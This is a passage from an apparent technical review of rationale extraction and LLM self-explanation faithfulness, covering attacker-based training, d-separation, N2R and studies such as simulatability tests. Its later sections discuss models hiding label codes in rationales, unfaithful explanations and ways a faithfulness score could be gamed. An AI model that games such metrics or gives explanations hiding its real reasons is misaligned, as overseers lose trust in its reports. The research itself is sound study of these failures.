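An honest positive phrase occurs in 90 of the positive reviews and 10 of the negative ones, so the attacker can use it only 10 times. The best answer to the phrase is (90 + 5)/110 = 0.864. By symmetry, the same holds for the negative signals.

| Selection | Loss without attacker | Loss with attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Honest words | 0.469 bits | 0.478 bits |
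| Code | 0.286 bits | 0.534 bits |

The words that carry real evidence now have the lower loss. As in the 2019 game with two opposing extractors, a rival can copy a trivial signal anywhere but real evidence only where it occurs. The calculation assumes that the attacker finds the code and that the predictor responds ideally. The attacker also cannot remove a shortcut already in the data, because a shortcut, like real evidence, is more common in one class.

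The team measured the effect by counting how often the attacker made the predictor choose the wrong label on beer reviews. The attacks succeeded very often against the 2016 design and about 50% of the time with the correction, the rate expected if the predictor guesses. The high rate before the correction is weaker evidence of codes than it appears, because many negative reviews contain real praise that an attacker could select. The rate near 50% shows mainly that the training worked as intended, because the correction trains the predictor to be undecided about these selections.

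The effect on rationales is a more independent test. At selection rates of about 10%, the results were:

| Data | 2016 design, accuracy | With attacker, accuracy | 2016 design, F1 | With attacker, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 79.7% | 82.8% | 48.8 | 57.8 |
| Beer smell | 82.9% | 86.3% | 63.7 | 66.6 |
| Beer palate | 84.7% | 86.6% | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| Hotel location | 97.5% | 97.5% | 47.1 | 51.7 |
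| Hotel service | 97.5% | 97.0% | 33.5 | 47.1 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 96.0% | 96.5% | 31.6 | 36.4 |

At higher selection rates on the beer reviews, F1 rose by 0.9 to 7.6 points. Adding the attacker to *FR* also raised F1 for beer appearance, from 50.8 to 57.7, and from 26.4 to 33.6 when both versions used BERT. For hotel service, the largest gain in F1 came with a slight loss of accuracy.

Part of the gain for beer appearance comes from selecting slightly more text, 10.8% instead of 10.1%, which raises the highest possible F1 from about 71 to 74. But the selection also became more accurate, with precision rising from 69.3% to 78.3%.

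The team trained each text model only once, always from the same random seed. A single run may be unrepresentative, since five runs of HardKuma on beer reviews in earlier work had produced F1 scores from 0 to 90. On two graph datasets, the team averaged five runs. Adding the attacker raised the 2016 design's F1 from 36.4 to 40.0 on one and from 43.2 to 44.6 on the other, and scores varied by nearly four points between runs. On text, the attacker improved on the 2016 design in all twelve comparisons, which would be unlikely by chance, but the size of any single gain, including the nine points for beer appearance, is uncertain.

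## 2023 to 2025: giving the extractor a goal other than accuracy

Sharing an encoder, adding an attacker and slowing down the predictor all change how the two networks learn, but the extractor's main goal is still to make the predictor accurate. Between 2023 and 2025, the group at Huazhong University of Science and Technology that developed *FR* published three methods that give the extractor a different goal. The predictor still learns to classify by lowering its cross-entropy. Each network is held fixed while the other learns, so each can have its own loss.

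### What the predictor's error hides

The same group also studied why accuracy is a poor guide for the extractor. *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that cross-entropy is the sum of H(Y | Z) and a Kullback–Leibler term that measures the predictor's misfit. Only H(Y | Z) matters under the maximum mutual information criterion, but the extractor learns from the sum. As in interlocking, good evidence can therefore get a poor score just because the predictor has rarely received it.

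To see how this happens, they trained the 2016 design on beer appearance with a selection rate of about 20% and compared the selections before and after each update. After about 100 epochs, each update changed only about 4% of the selection, or about two words in a long review. The selections' overlap with human marks had stopped improving by then. Accuracy kept rising on the training reviews but not on the validation reviews, so the predictor was overfitting to an almost fixed set of selections.

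In a second test, Liu and colleagues gave predictors trained on hotel reviews the words that people had marked. Some predictors were less accurate with these words than with the extractor's own selection. Liu and colleagues attribute this to misfit, because they assume that the marked words leave the least uncertainty about the label. But a shortcut or a code can carry more information about the label than the marked words do, so a predictor could be more accurate with the extractor's selection even without misfit.

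Training the predictor on random selections, as REAL-X does, should make it evaluate all selections equally well. The team trained a predictor this way for 300 epochs, then trained an extractor against the fixed predictor for another 300, but the extractor failed to find good rationales. People had marked only about 18% of the text as relevant, so most of the words in a typical random selection were irrelevant.

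Their milder remedy is to swap about 30% of the selected words during training for unselected words from the same review, so the predictor also learns about selections close to the current one. Over five runs, average F1 against human annotations rose from 66.5 to 72.0 for beer appearance and from 51.2 to 59.9 for palate. These gains came with accuracy still as the extractor's goal, so any method that replaces that goal should be compared with them.

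### Leaving the rest of the text with nothing to add

In *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, Liu and colleagues look for a rationale that makes the rest of the text uninformative about the label. In their beer-brand example, taste is connected to the smell rating only through the brand and the smell, so once the smell words are known, the taste words don't help predict the rating. In causal diagram terms, the smell words *d-separate* the taste words from the rating, meaning they block every path between the two.

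Liu and colleagues prove that if the label has no influence on the text, a selection d-separates the remaining words from the label exactly when it contains all of the label's direct causes. A selection with extra words also qualifies, so a length limit has to keep those out. To find such a selection, the extractor minimizes

KL(P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | Z))

plus the usual penalties for length and scattered words. The predictor learns to classify both full texts and rationales, and its outputs take the place of the true probabilities. The extractor then tries to make the prediction from the rationale match the prediction from the full text.

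This goal is closer to the old one than it looks. The information that the full text carries about the label splits into two parts:

I(Y; X) = I(Y; Z) + I(Y; X | Z)

The data fix the left side, and the last term is the average of the divergence that the extractor minimizes, so minimizing that term maximizes I(Y; Z). With a perfect predictor, the d-separation objective therefore ranks all selections exactly as the maximum mutual information criterion does. The two differ in how training approximates that ranking.

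The incentive to encode the label also remains. In the earlier example, the predictor was right 95% of the time with a code and 90% of the time with honest words. If 95% is also the best possible from the full text, the divergence is zero for the code and 0.183 bits for the honest words, the same gap as before. Liu and colleagues argue that the smell words also separate the choice of words from the rating, which would make a code useless. But this applies only to rationales that include the smell words, and a code can reach the same optimum without them.

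The method nevertheless did well against a planted code. In the first-word test from the *FR* paper, its F1 was 63.1, compared with 51.0 for *FR* and 8.8 for the 2016 design. A likely reason is that the same predictor also has to classify full texts, which makes it harder to rely on a code. The 2016 design was still the most accurate of the three, at 87.6% compared with 84.2% for the new method.

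The method also worked with BERT, with an F1 of 87.1 on the less correlated appearance reviews, compared with 29.8 for *FR* and 14.7 for the 2016 design. With small recurrent networks, *FR* was slightly ahead (82.8 against 80.1). Liu and colleagues warn that results with pretrained models depend heavily on the training settings.

The assumption that the label does not influence the text is doubtful for the beer reviews. The paper describes annotators who read the comments on smell and then assign the rating. But BeerAdvocate reviewers rate the beer and write the text themselves, so their opinion of the smell can affect both the rating and other parts of the review. If a good smell rating leads to more praise in the overall verdict, as in the example behind invariant rationalization, the verdict still helps predict the rating after the smell words are known, so the extractor would have to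 select the verdict as well as the smell words.

### Scoring a selection by what it leaves behind

*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* turns the comparison around. The extractor removes its selection from the text and tries to change the prediction as much as possible. If X₋Z is the remaining text, the extractor maximizes

KL(P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | X₋Z))

Removing a shortcut changes nothing while the real reason is still in the text, so a shortcut gets the same score as irrelevant words. Earlier methods added a penalty for shortcuts to the accuracy goal, but its weight is hard to set. If the weight is too small, shortcuts still score higher than irrelevant words, and if it is too large, the penalty hides the difference between irrelevant words and the real reason.

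The beer-brand example shows how the three goals differ. Smell words agree with the smell rating 90% of the time, and taste words agree with it 75.6% of the time because of the brand. All values are in bits:

| Selection | Information about the rating (maximize) | Divergence using the selection alone (minimize) | Divergence using the remaining text (maximize) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |
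| Taste words | 0.198 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Smell words | 0.531 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Smell and taste words | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |

The first two columns always add up to 0.531, so they give the same ranking. An extractor that starts with neutral words can improve either score by moving to the taste words. It can improve the last column's score only by moving to the smell words, which should make the real reason easier to find.

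The last row shows the weakness of this approach. Once the extractor has selected the smell words, adding the taste words raises the score by another 0.198 bits, because taste words left unselected would still help predict the rating. Under the maximum mutual information criterion, adding them at this point would not raise the score. The new goal gives no reward for selecting shortcuts until the extractor has found the real reason, and then rewards it for adding them. The leftover predictor of 2019 creates the same incentive, and in both cases only the length limit counteracts it.

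The rationales also may not be faithful. The predictor trains on full texts and on the words left after the rationale is removed, but never on the rationale alone. If it makes the final prediction from the full text, unselected words can affect the result. Guaranteeing that they can't would require another predictor trained only on the selected words, as in FRESH. The paper reports how well the rationales match human annotations, but not how accurately a model predicts from them.

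On beer reviews with their natural correlations, the F1 scores at selection rates of about 10% were:

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 design, figures used in 2023 | 23.6 | 37.6 | 24.0 |
| 2016 design, figures used in 2024 | 60.0 | 43.5 | 52.4 |
| *FR* | 52.6 | 52.1 | 42.3 |
| Noise injection | 59.2 | 57.2 | 23.1 |
| D-separation objective | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 |
| Remaining-text objective | 65.7 | 68.1 | 63.5 |

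The remaining-text objective does best on all three aspects, and its lead is largest on palate. But the first two rows show how much such comparisons depend on the baseline. For the 2023 paper, the researchers copied the results for the 2016 design from Yue and colleagues. The 2024 paper has new and much higher results for that design. On palate, the new results reduce the d-separation objective's lead over the 2016 design from 29 points to less than one.

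The table also shows that methods with similar accuracy can differ widely in rationale quality. On smell, *FR* and the d-separation objective predicted almost equally well (87.7% and 87.5%), but their F1 scores differ by nearly 14 points. On hotel cleanliness, noise injection, which keeps accuracy as the goal, scored slightly higher than the remaining-text objective (37.6 against 36.6).

### When a second clue adds little

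*Breaking Free from MMI* objects to the accuracy goal for a reason that applies even without shortcuts. Suppose a review contains two clues to an evenly split label. Each agrees with the label 90% of the time, and their errors are independent once the label is known. The first clue provides 0.531 bits of information. With both clues, there are two cases:

- The clues agree in 82% of reviews. They are then right 98.8% of the time, which leaves 0.095 bits of uncertainty.
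- The clues disagree in 18% of reviews. The label is then a coin toss, which leaves 1 bit.

The average is 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.258 bits. Together the clues provide 0.742 bits, so the second adds only 0.211. Accuracy stays at 90%, because the predictor is right in the 81% of reviews where both clues are right and in half of the 18% where they disagree. An extractor that has found one clue therefore gets little reward for finding the other, and none if the reward is accuracy.

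The sigmoid function in the predictor's last step makes this worse, because it flattens out at high scores. Raising the score from 0 to 2 increases the probability from 50% to 88%, but raising the score from 2 to 4 increases the probability only to 98%.

Returns can also increase. The word *not* is almost uninformative by itself but can reverse the meaning of *pleasant*, and according to the paper's appendix, a second part can add more than it would alone. The remaining-text objective has increasing returns in the two-clue example. Removing one clue lowers the information in the text by 0.211 bits, and removing the other lowers it by a further 0.531 bits. The extractor therefore has a weaker incentive to select the first clue but a stronger one to add the second.

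The team's experiment with marked words and random replacements shows diminishing returns in practice. In the beer-smell reviews, cross-entropy and accuracy improved more slowly once more than about 60% of the marked words were in place. The norm of the encoder's output, by contrast, grew faster as the share of marked words rose.

### Rewarding a strong response

The encoder's output is a list of numbers. Its *norm* is the square root of the sum of their squares, so the list (3, 4) has a norm of 5. The new method, N2R (short for "norm to rationale"), trains the two networks with these losses:

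extractor: −log ‖Enc(Z)‖

predictor: cross-entropy

Here Enc(Z) is the encoder's output for the rationale Z. The usual penalties for length and scattered words also apply to the extractor, but it no longer learns directly from the labels.

The idea comes from research on detecting inputs unlike the training data. A trained network tends to respond to a limited set of patterns, and inputs without them produce outputs close to zero. In the paper's toy example, a layer receives four numbers but ignores the last. The input (1, 0, 0, 0) produces (1, 1, 1), with a norm of 1.73, while (0, 0, 0, 1) produces only zeros. A large norm should indicate that the network has learned to use the input.

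The appendix gives a proof that the norm grows in proportion to the share of useful content. The proof assumes that every useful part of the input contributes equally, which may not hold, according to the paper. Even under this assumption, the loss has diminishing returns because of the logarithm. Going from 20% to 40% useful content lowers it by as much as going from 40% to 80%. The diminishing returns are probably weaker in practice, since the measured norm grew faster than proportionally.

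The team also combined the two goals by adding the cross-entropy to the extractor's loss. Accuracy gives the extractor more guidance early in training, when it has found little evidence, and the norm gives more later on. The table compares average F1 over five runs at selection rates of about 15%, including the word swaps from the group's study of cross-entropy:

| Method | Extractor's goal | Beer appearance | Beer smell | Hotel service | Hotel cleanliness |
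|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | Accuracy | 66.5 | 65.8 | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| With attacker | Accuracy | 67.1 | 67.6 | 47.1 | 36.5 |
| With word swaps | Accuracy | 72.0 | 70.0 | 48.0 | 38.3 |
| N2R | Norm | 72.7 | 68.7 | 48.6 | 39.8 |
| N2R, combined | Norm and accuracy | 75.2 | 71.3 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

N2R improves on the 2016 design in all four tasks. It also predicts more accurately, at 82.3% against 78.2% for beer appearance and 86.9% against 81.7% for smell, even though its extractor is not trained for accuracy. This fits the finding that joint training often fails to achieve its own objective. The F1 gain for smell is uncertain because the 2016 design's results had a standard deviation of 10.4 points between runs. N2R's standard deviation was 1.1 points, so its clearest advantage on this task is stability.

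In a test on photographs, the models had to tell water birds from land birds. N2R's selection matched the bird's outline with an F1 of 49.1, against 35.0 for the 2016 design, and its accuracy was 86.5%, against 81.3%. In one picture, the 2016 design selected a small part of the bird and much of the water, while N2R selected the whole bird.

These results support changing how the extractor learns, but not dropping accuracy as its goal. Swapping words keeps that goal, and it scores within 1.5 points of N2R on three tasks and beats it on the fourth. The best results come from adding accuracy back to the extractor's loss.

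### A large norm without any effect on the label

A large norm shows that the encoder responds strongly to the selected words, but not that the response affects the label. Suppose the encoder's output has two numbers, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first to get the score for "positive". The output (5, 5) has a norm of 7.1 but a score of 0, so the predictor gives a probability of 50%, as if it had received nothing. The output (1, 0) has a norm of 1 and a score of 1, which gives a probability of 73%. N2R would rank the rationale that produced (5, 5) higher. Training may make such cases rare, because the encoder learns to produce outputs that the last layer can use, but the objective does not rule them out.

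The norm also does not separate reasons from shortcuts. If the predictor has learned to predict the smell rating from taste words, it will respond strongly to them, and the extractor will be rewarded for selecting them. Because the predictor learns only from what the extractor selects, an early mistake can still reinforce itself.

N2R has one advantage over the accuracy goal, which is that a given selection earns the same reward whatever the label is. If the encoder responds strongly to a full stop, the extractor gains as much by selecting it in a negative review as in a positive one, so the extractor has no direct incentive to use the full stop as a signal for one class. The combined version restores that incentive because it includes the cross-entropy. In both versions, however, the extractor reads the whole text, and its selection can still depend on what it infers about the label. The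 paper does not test for encoding, for example with a planted code or an independent evaluator such as EVAL-X.

The paper measures overlap with human marks, which favors methods that collect more of a marked passage. The beer annotations cover whole sentences, as *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* notes, so an extractor that adds the rest of a sentence to *pleasant ruby color* gets a higher score even if the prediction doesn't depend on the added words. Whether it should add them depends on the purpose of the rationale. A rationale meant to be sufficient can omit a second clue that leaves the prediction unchanged, but one meant to be comprehensive must include it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their study of cross-entropy that overlap may not be a perfect measure.

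The evidence for all three goals also comes mainly from the group that proposed them. The results are averaged over five runs, which makes them stronger evidence than the single runs in some of the group's other work. But the 2016 design's scores changed substantially between 2023 and 2024, so independent replication matters.

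## 2023 to 2026: language models that write their own explanations

A large language model can classify a text and explain the result without a separate extractor. It generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. A user can therefore ask for the rating of a beer review and then for the reason. This works for almost any task, usually without extra training, but it gives up the guarantee that unselected words cannot affect the prediction. The model's input includes the whole review both when it answers and when it explains. If it answers "positive" and gives *pleasant ruby color* as the reason, the answer may still have depended on *caramel*, and may not have depended on the stated reason at all.

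The model may list words from the text, as an extractor does, or write a few sentences after its answer. It may also write out its reasoning before answering, which researchers call *chain of thought*. An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it. When the reasoning comes first, the model generates the answer from both the prompt and the reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the answer, but the answer may still come straight from the prompt. A user could ensure that the answer depends only on the listed words by giving those words alone to a fresh copy of the model and using that copy's answer. This would recreate the two-network design and its main weakness, which is that the copy that listed the words could already have chosen a label.

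### Small extractors and Llama-3.1-8B

The group that developed N2R and A2I compared both methods with Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters. They tested one version with two example reviews and their rationales in the prompt, and another that they fine-tuned (trained further) on reviews with labels but no rationales. The table shows human-overlap F1, with selection rates in parentheses. The researchers did not limit how much text Llama selected, because language models count poorly, so its selection rates are calculated from its precision and recall.

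| Data | N2R | 2016 design with A2I | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 72.7 (14.8%) | 57.8 (10.8%) | 60.2 (9.9%) | 15.7 (19.2%) |
| Beer smell | 68.7 (14.9%) | 66.6 (9.8%) | 59.8 (10.8%) | 20.6 (21.1%) |
| Beer palate | – | 62.0 (10.9%) | 50.4 (8.6%) | 16.4 (21.2%) |
| Hotel location | – | 51.7 (9.0%) | 46.8 (5.7%) | 51.6 (11.0%) |
| Hotel service | 48.6 (15.1%) | 47.1 (11.6%) | 53.3 (6.0%) | 48.3 (13.1%) |
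| Hotel cleanliness | 39.8 (14.8%) | 36.4 (9.7%) | 39.9 (5.1%) | 41.1 (9.7%) |

The researchers conclude that their small networks are competitive, and these scores support that. But N2R's large lead on beer appearance comes mostly from selecting more text. At Llama's selection rate of 9.9%, its F1 would be only about 70 even if everything it selected were correct. A2I selects about as much text as the fine-tuned Llama on the beer reviews. Llama scores slightly higher than A2I on appearance but much lower on smell and palate.

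On hotel reviews, the fine-tuned Llama selects far fewer words than the small extractors and is more precise. For service, people had marked 77.3% of the words it selected, compared with 42.8% for N2R. For cleanliness, where training for accuracy had produced especially poor rationales, the figures are 54.9% and 31.8%.

Given only two examples, Llama did worse than random selection at picking out the text about a beer's appearance. Of the words it selected, 15.4% were in the marked text, which makes up 18.5% of the reviews. In one published example, it judged the tone of the whole review and quoted praise for the taste instead of the sentence about the beer's color. It apparently had trouble keeping to one aspect, as do extractors trained on correlated ratings.

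None of these scores shows whether Llama's answers depended on the words it listed.

### Whether the listed words affect the answer

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested both plausibility and faithfulness in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*. They asked language models to classify sentence pairs, factual claims and short biographies of medical workers, and to list the words behind each label. For comparison, they ranked the words by attribution scores, including one that multiplies each word's gradient by its numerical representation. Each method could select as many words as people had marked.

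To test faithfulness, they masked the selected words and counted how often the predicted label changed. Before fine-tuning, this test was nearly useless for the sentence pairs and factual claims. Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B gave almost every input the same label, and even masking the whole text changed fewer than 2% of their predictions. Fine-tuning on the labels fixed this. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

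| Measure | Sentence pairs | Factual claims | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, listed words, before fine-tuning | 43.1 | 28.8 | 60.0 |
| F1, listed words, after | 30.0 | 32.6 | 59.8 |
| F1, gradient scores, before | 44.6 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| F1, gradient scores, after | 49.2 | 36.3 | 46.7 |
| Labels changed by masking listed words, after | 22.3% | 11.3% | 16.1% |
| Labels changed by masking top gradient words, after | 46.0% | 14.0% | 18.8% |
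| Labels changed by masking random words, after | 28.3% | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| Labels changed by masking human-marked words, after | 51.0% | 18.0% | 22.3% |

Fine-tuning improved classification but did not reliably bring the words the models listed closer to those humans marked, and on sentence pairs it made the match much worse. The gradient scores moved closer to the human marks on all three tasks. After fine-tuning, the best attribution method was more faithful than the listed words for all three open models on every task. On sentence pairs, the words that Llama-3-8B listed affected its answer less than random words did.

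Part of this gap may come from poor instruction-following. The models sometimes listed too few words or words that weren't in the text, so less of the input was masked. Fine-tuning on labels alone may also have made them worse at following a request for reasons. Whatever the cause, an explanation that leaves out the influential words is unfaithful. The human-marked words did better than every automatic method in seven of nine combinations of model and task, so plausible words can also be the ones that matter to the model.

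Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They used film sentences in English, Danish and Italian, and news articles with possible signs of forced labor. They compared the words the models selected with the words people marked, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the English film sentences, three of four models scored between 0.53 and 0.60. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces the answer's score back through the network to the input words, mostly scored close to zero. Agreement was lower on the news articles, ranging from 0.06 to 0.44. Masking the selected words lowered the probability of the correct answer by similar amounts whether the models, relevance propagation or people had selected them.

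They asked the model for reasons only when it had classified the text correctly, whereas Fayyaz and colleagues also included texts it had misclassified. They also used a different attribution method, which often gave the most weight to words in the instructions instead of the text being classified. The models could already do the sentiment task, with accuracies between 85% and 100% in English.

The two studies largely agree on the biographies, the only task in the other study that the models did well without fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, all three open models listed words that were closer to the human marks than the words any attribution method picked. The faithfulness results were mixed. Llama-3-8B's own words were more faithful than those from the attribution methods, while the other two models' words were less faithful. Prompted rationales seem to look good when the task is easy for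 the model, but neither study shows that they are reliably more faithful than attribution scores.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an explanation helps others predict what the model will do next, rather than deleting words, which is a poor test for an explanation such as "I gave more weight to the patient's age than to the cholesterol level". The study used 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas.

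A model reads a short profile, for example of a patient, answers a yes-or-no question and explains its answer. Five language models then predict its answer for a similar profile from the same dataset, differing in at most two features. They predict once without the explanation and once with it. The measure, *normalized simulatability gain*, is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

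If the explanation raises the predictors' accuracy from 80% to 85%, the NSG is 0.05/0.20 = 25%, meaning the explanation removed a quarter of their errors. A score of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it misled the predictors.

Across 7,000 pairs of profiles, every model's explanations helped on average, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%). The average NSG was 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models answer inconsistently. Knowing Qwen3-32B's most likely answer every time would have given an NSG of 77.8%, while its explanations achieved 35.6%.

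Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that it would avoid intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. The inconsistency showed only when the two cases were compared, because each explanation would have sounded reasonable by itself.

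An explanation can also help prediction without revealing anything specific to the model, for instance by pointing out facts that any sensible model would use. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues substituted explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Across the five families, the substitutes provided 88 to 95% of the benefit of the models' own explanations. A substitute may still have described the model's reasons correctly, if both models used the same ones, but most of the gain does not depend on information that only the model has about itself.

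Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a similar test to compare the different forms of explanation. Three open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. The table shows the change in the share of answers predicted exactly:

| Explanation | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
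| Written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, by attribution | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential word or phrase, by attribution | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Reasoning written before the answer was by far the most useful, and explanations written afterwards were less useful than naming the sentence that had most influenced the answer. However, Llama-3-8B's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama itself by 24.0 points and about the other two models by 18.2 points on average. Much of its value therefore comes from the information it contains about the passage. In one published example, the reasoning includes the fact that the passage never mentions the office in the other question, which makes the answer almost obvious.

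### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Since models don't reliably give faithful explanations when asked, several groups have trained them to do so. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used an attribution method to find the word that probably mattered most to each prediction, then trained models on explanations built around that word. Faithfulness improved on three classification tasks and in three styles of explanation. Training in one style also improved faithfulness in the others, and the models showed signs of improvement on new tasks.

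Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, trained directly on a faithfulness score. They calculate how much each word of a question contributed to the model's answer, and how much it contributed to the text of the explanation. They then compare the two rankings by Spearman's rank correlation:

1 − 6 Σ d² / (m(m² − 1))

Here m is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. With four words, identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. Swapping only the top two words gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

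For each multiple-choice question, the model wrote five explanations, and the best- and worst-scoring ones formed a pair. *Direct preference optimization* then trained the model to make the better explanation more likely relative to the worse one. For Llama-3.1-8B on commonsense questions, the average score rose from 0.18 to 0.21, while accuracy fell slightly, from 70.3% to 69.7%. Training only on the best explanations lowered the score to 0.11.

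The improvement is small in absolute terms. The best of five explanations from the untrained model scored 0.31 on average, so generating five and keeping the best would have raised the score more than training did. However, that requires calculating attributions for every explanation, which takes a lot of computation.

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem. Training a model to explain its behavior also changes that behavior. Suppose a model answers A when a multiple-choice question includes the hint "A", and B without the hint. It is then trained to say that removing the hint would change its answer to B. After this training, it may answer B with or without the hint, so the explanation it learned is no longer true.

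Guo and colleagues use a loss that combines the cross-entropy of the explanations with a penalty for moving away from the original model's answers. The penalty reduces the change in behavior but doesn't eliminate it. All the training explanations described the original model. Yet when the original and trained models' behavior required different explanations, the trained model's explanations matched its own behavior in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral judgments of people's stories and 63% for refusals of requests. Guo and colleagues call this *introspective coupling*. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the original model's behavior better than the trained model's.

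The effect also extended to new behavior. The researchers trained a model to answer questions full of invented words, without giving it any explanations. It then correctly predicted how its answers would change for 90.5% of these questions and for 79.8% of new ones of the same kind. Changes to the network's internal values that shifted an answer also tended to shift the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the network partly uses the same computation to answer and to explain.

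Such training could be practical because the explanations don't need constant updating. In one experiment, the training explanations came from Llama-3.1-8B, although the correct explanations for Llama and Qwen3-8B agreed only 53% of the time. Qwen3-8B still learned to describe itself better than it described Llama, though the share of correct explanations fell from 88% to 69%. In tests where the training explanations kept changing, they had to agree with the model's current behavior about 70% of the time for the effect to appear.

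The task is narrow, however, because the question always names the hint or other cue and asks what would happen without it. The model never has to find the cause itself. The skill also may not require special access to the model's own workings. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B were both trained on records of how edits to a prompt change Qwen3-8B's behavior, Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict those changes about as well as Qwen3-8B did.

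### Whether a faithfulness score can be gamed

Training for accuracy rewarded codes because they lowered prediction error as much as real evidence did. Similarly, a model trained to raise a faithfulness score can learn to do so without giving faithful explanations. For example, a model trained to change its label whenever its listed words are masked could learn to respond to the masks, regardless of what the words had contributed. Masking random words as a control would detect this.

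Admoni and colleagues found that their gains carried over to other datasets but not to other attribution methods. A model trained with LIME scores improved little when scored with a gradient-based method, and vice versa. They argue that the methods measure different things and that the model was not exploiting quirks of one method. Their evidence is that cosine similarity, another way of comparing the attributions, also improved, although they had not trained for it.

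This evidence is weak because both comparisons use the same attributions, so a quirk of LIME that affects those attributions could raise both scores. The two attribution methods also agreed on the best of five explanations only about 20% of the time, which is what chance would produce. A higher score under one method is therefore hard to interpret as a general improvement in faithfulness. The score also measures which words made the explanation likely, not what it claims, so a false explanation can score well if it depends on the same words as the answer.

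Mayne and colleagues suggest that their measure could also be used as a training target. It has some protection against private codes, since the predictors are separate models that never trained with the one being explained. A model also can't raise its score just by becoming more predictable, because the predictors' accuracy without the explanation would rise too. But a model could learn to add forecasts such as "I would answer yes for any patient over 60". Correct forecasts would help the predictors even if age had nothing to do with the original answer. Training against a fixed set of predictors could also teach a model to exploit their mistakes, as an extractor can with a badly trained evaluator.

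A model trained with Guo and colleagues' method could make its explanations correct by changing its behavior. If it learned to ignore every hint, the explanation "my answer would not change" would always be true. The method limits this by penalizing the model for moving away from its original answers, and the researchers checked that the trained model's behavior had not merely become easier for any model to explain.

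These experiments mostly use questions where a model has little incentive to hide its reasons. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations that are faithful in such cases would still be faithful if the model had that incentive.
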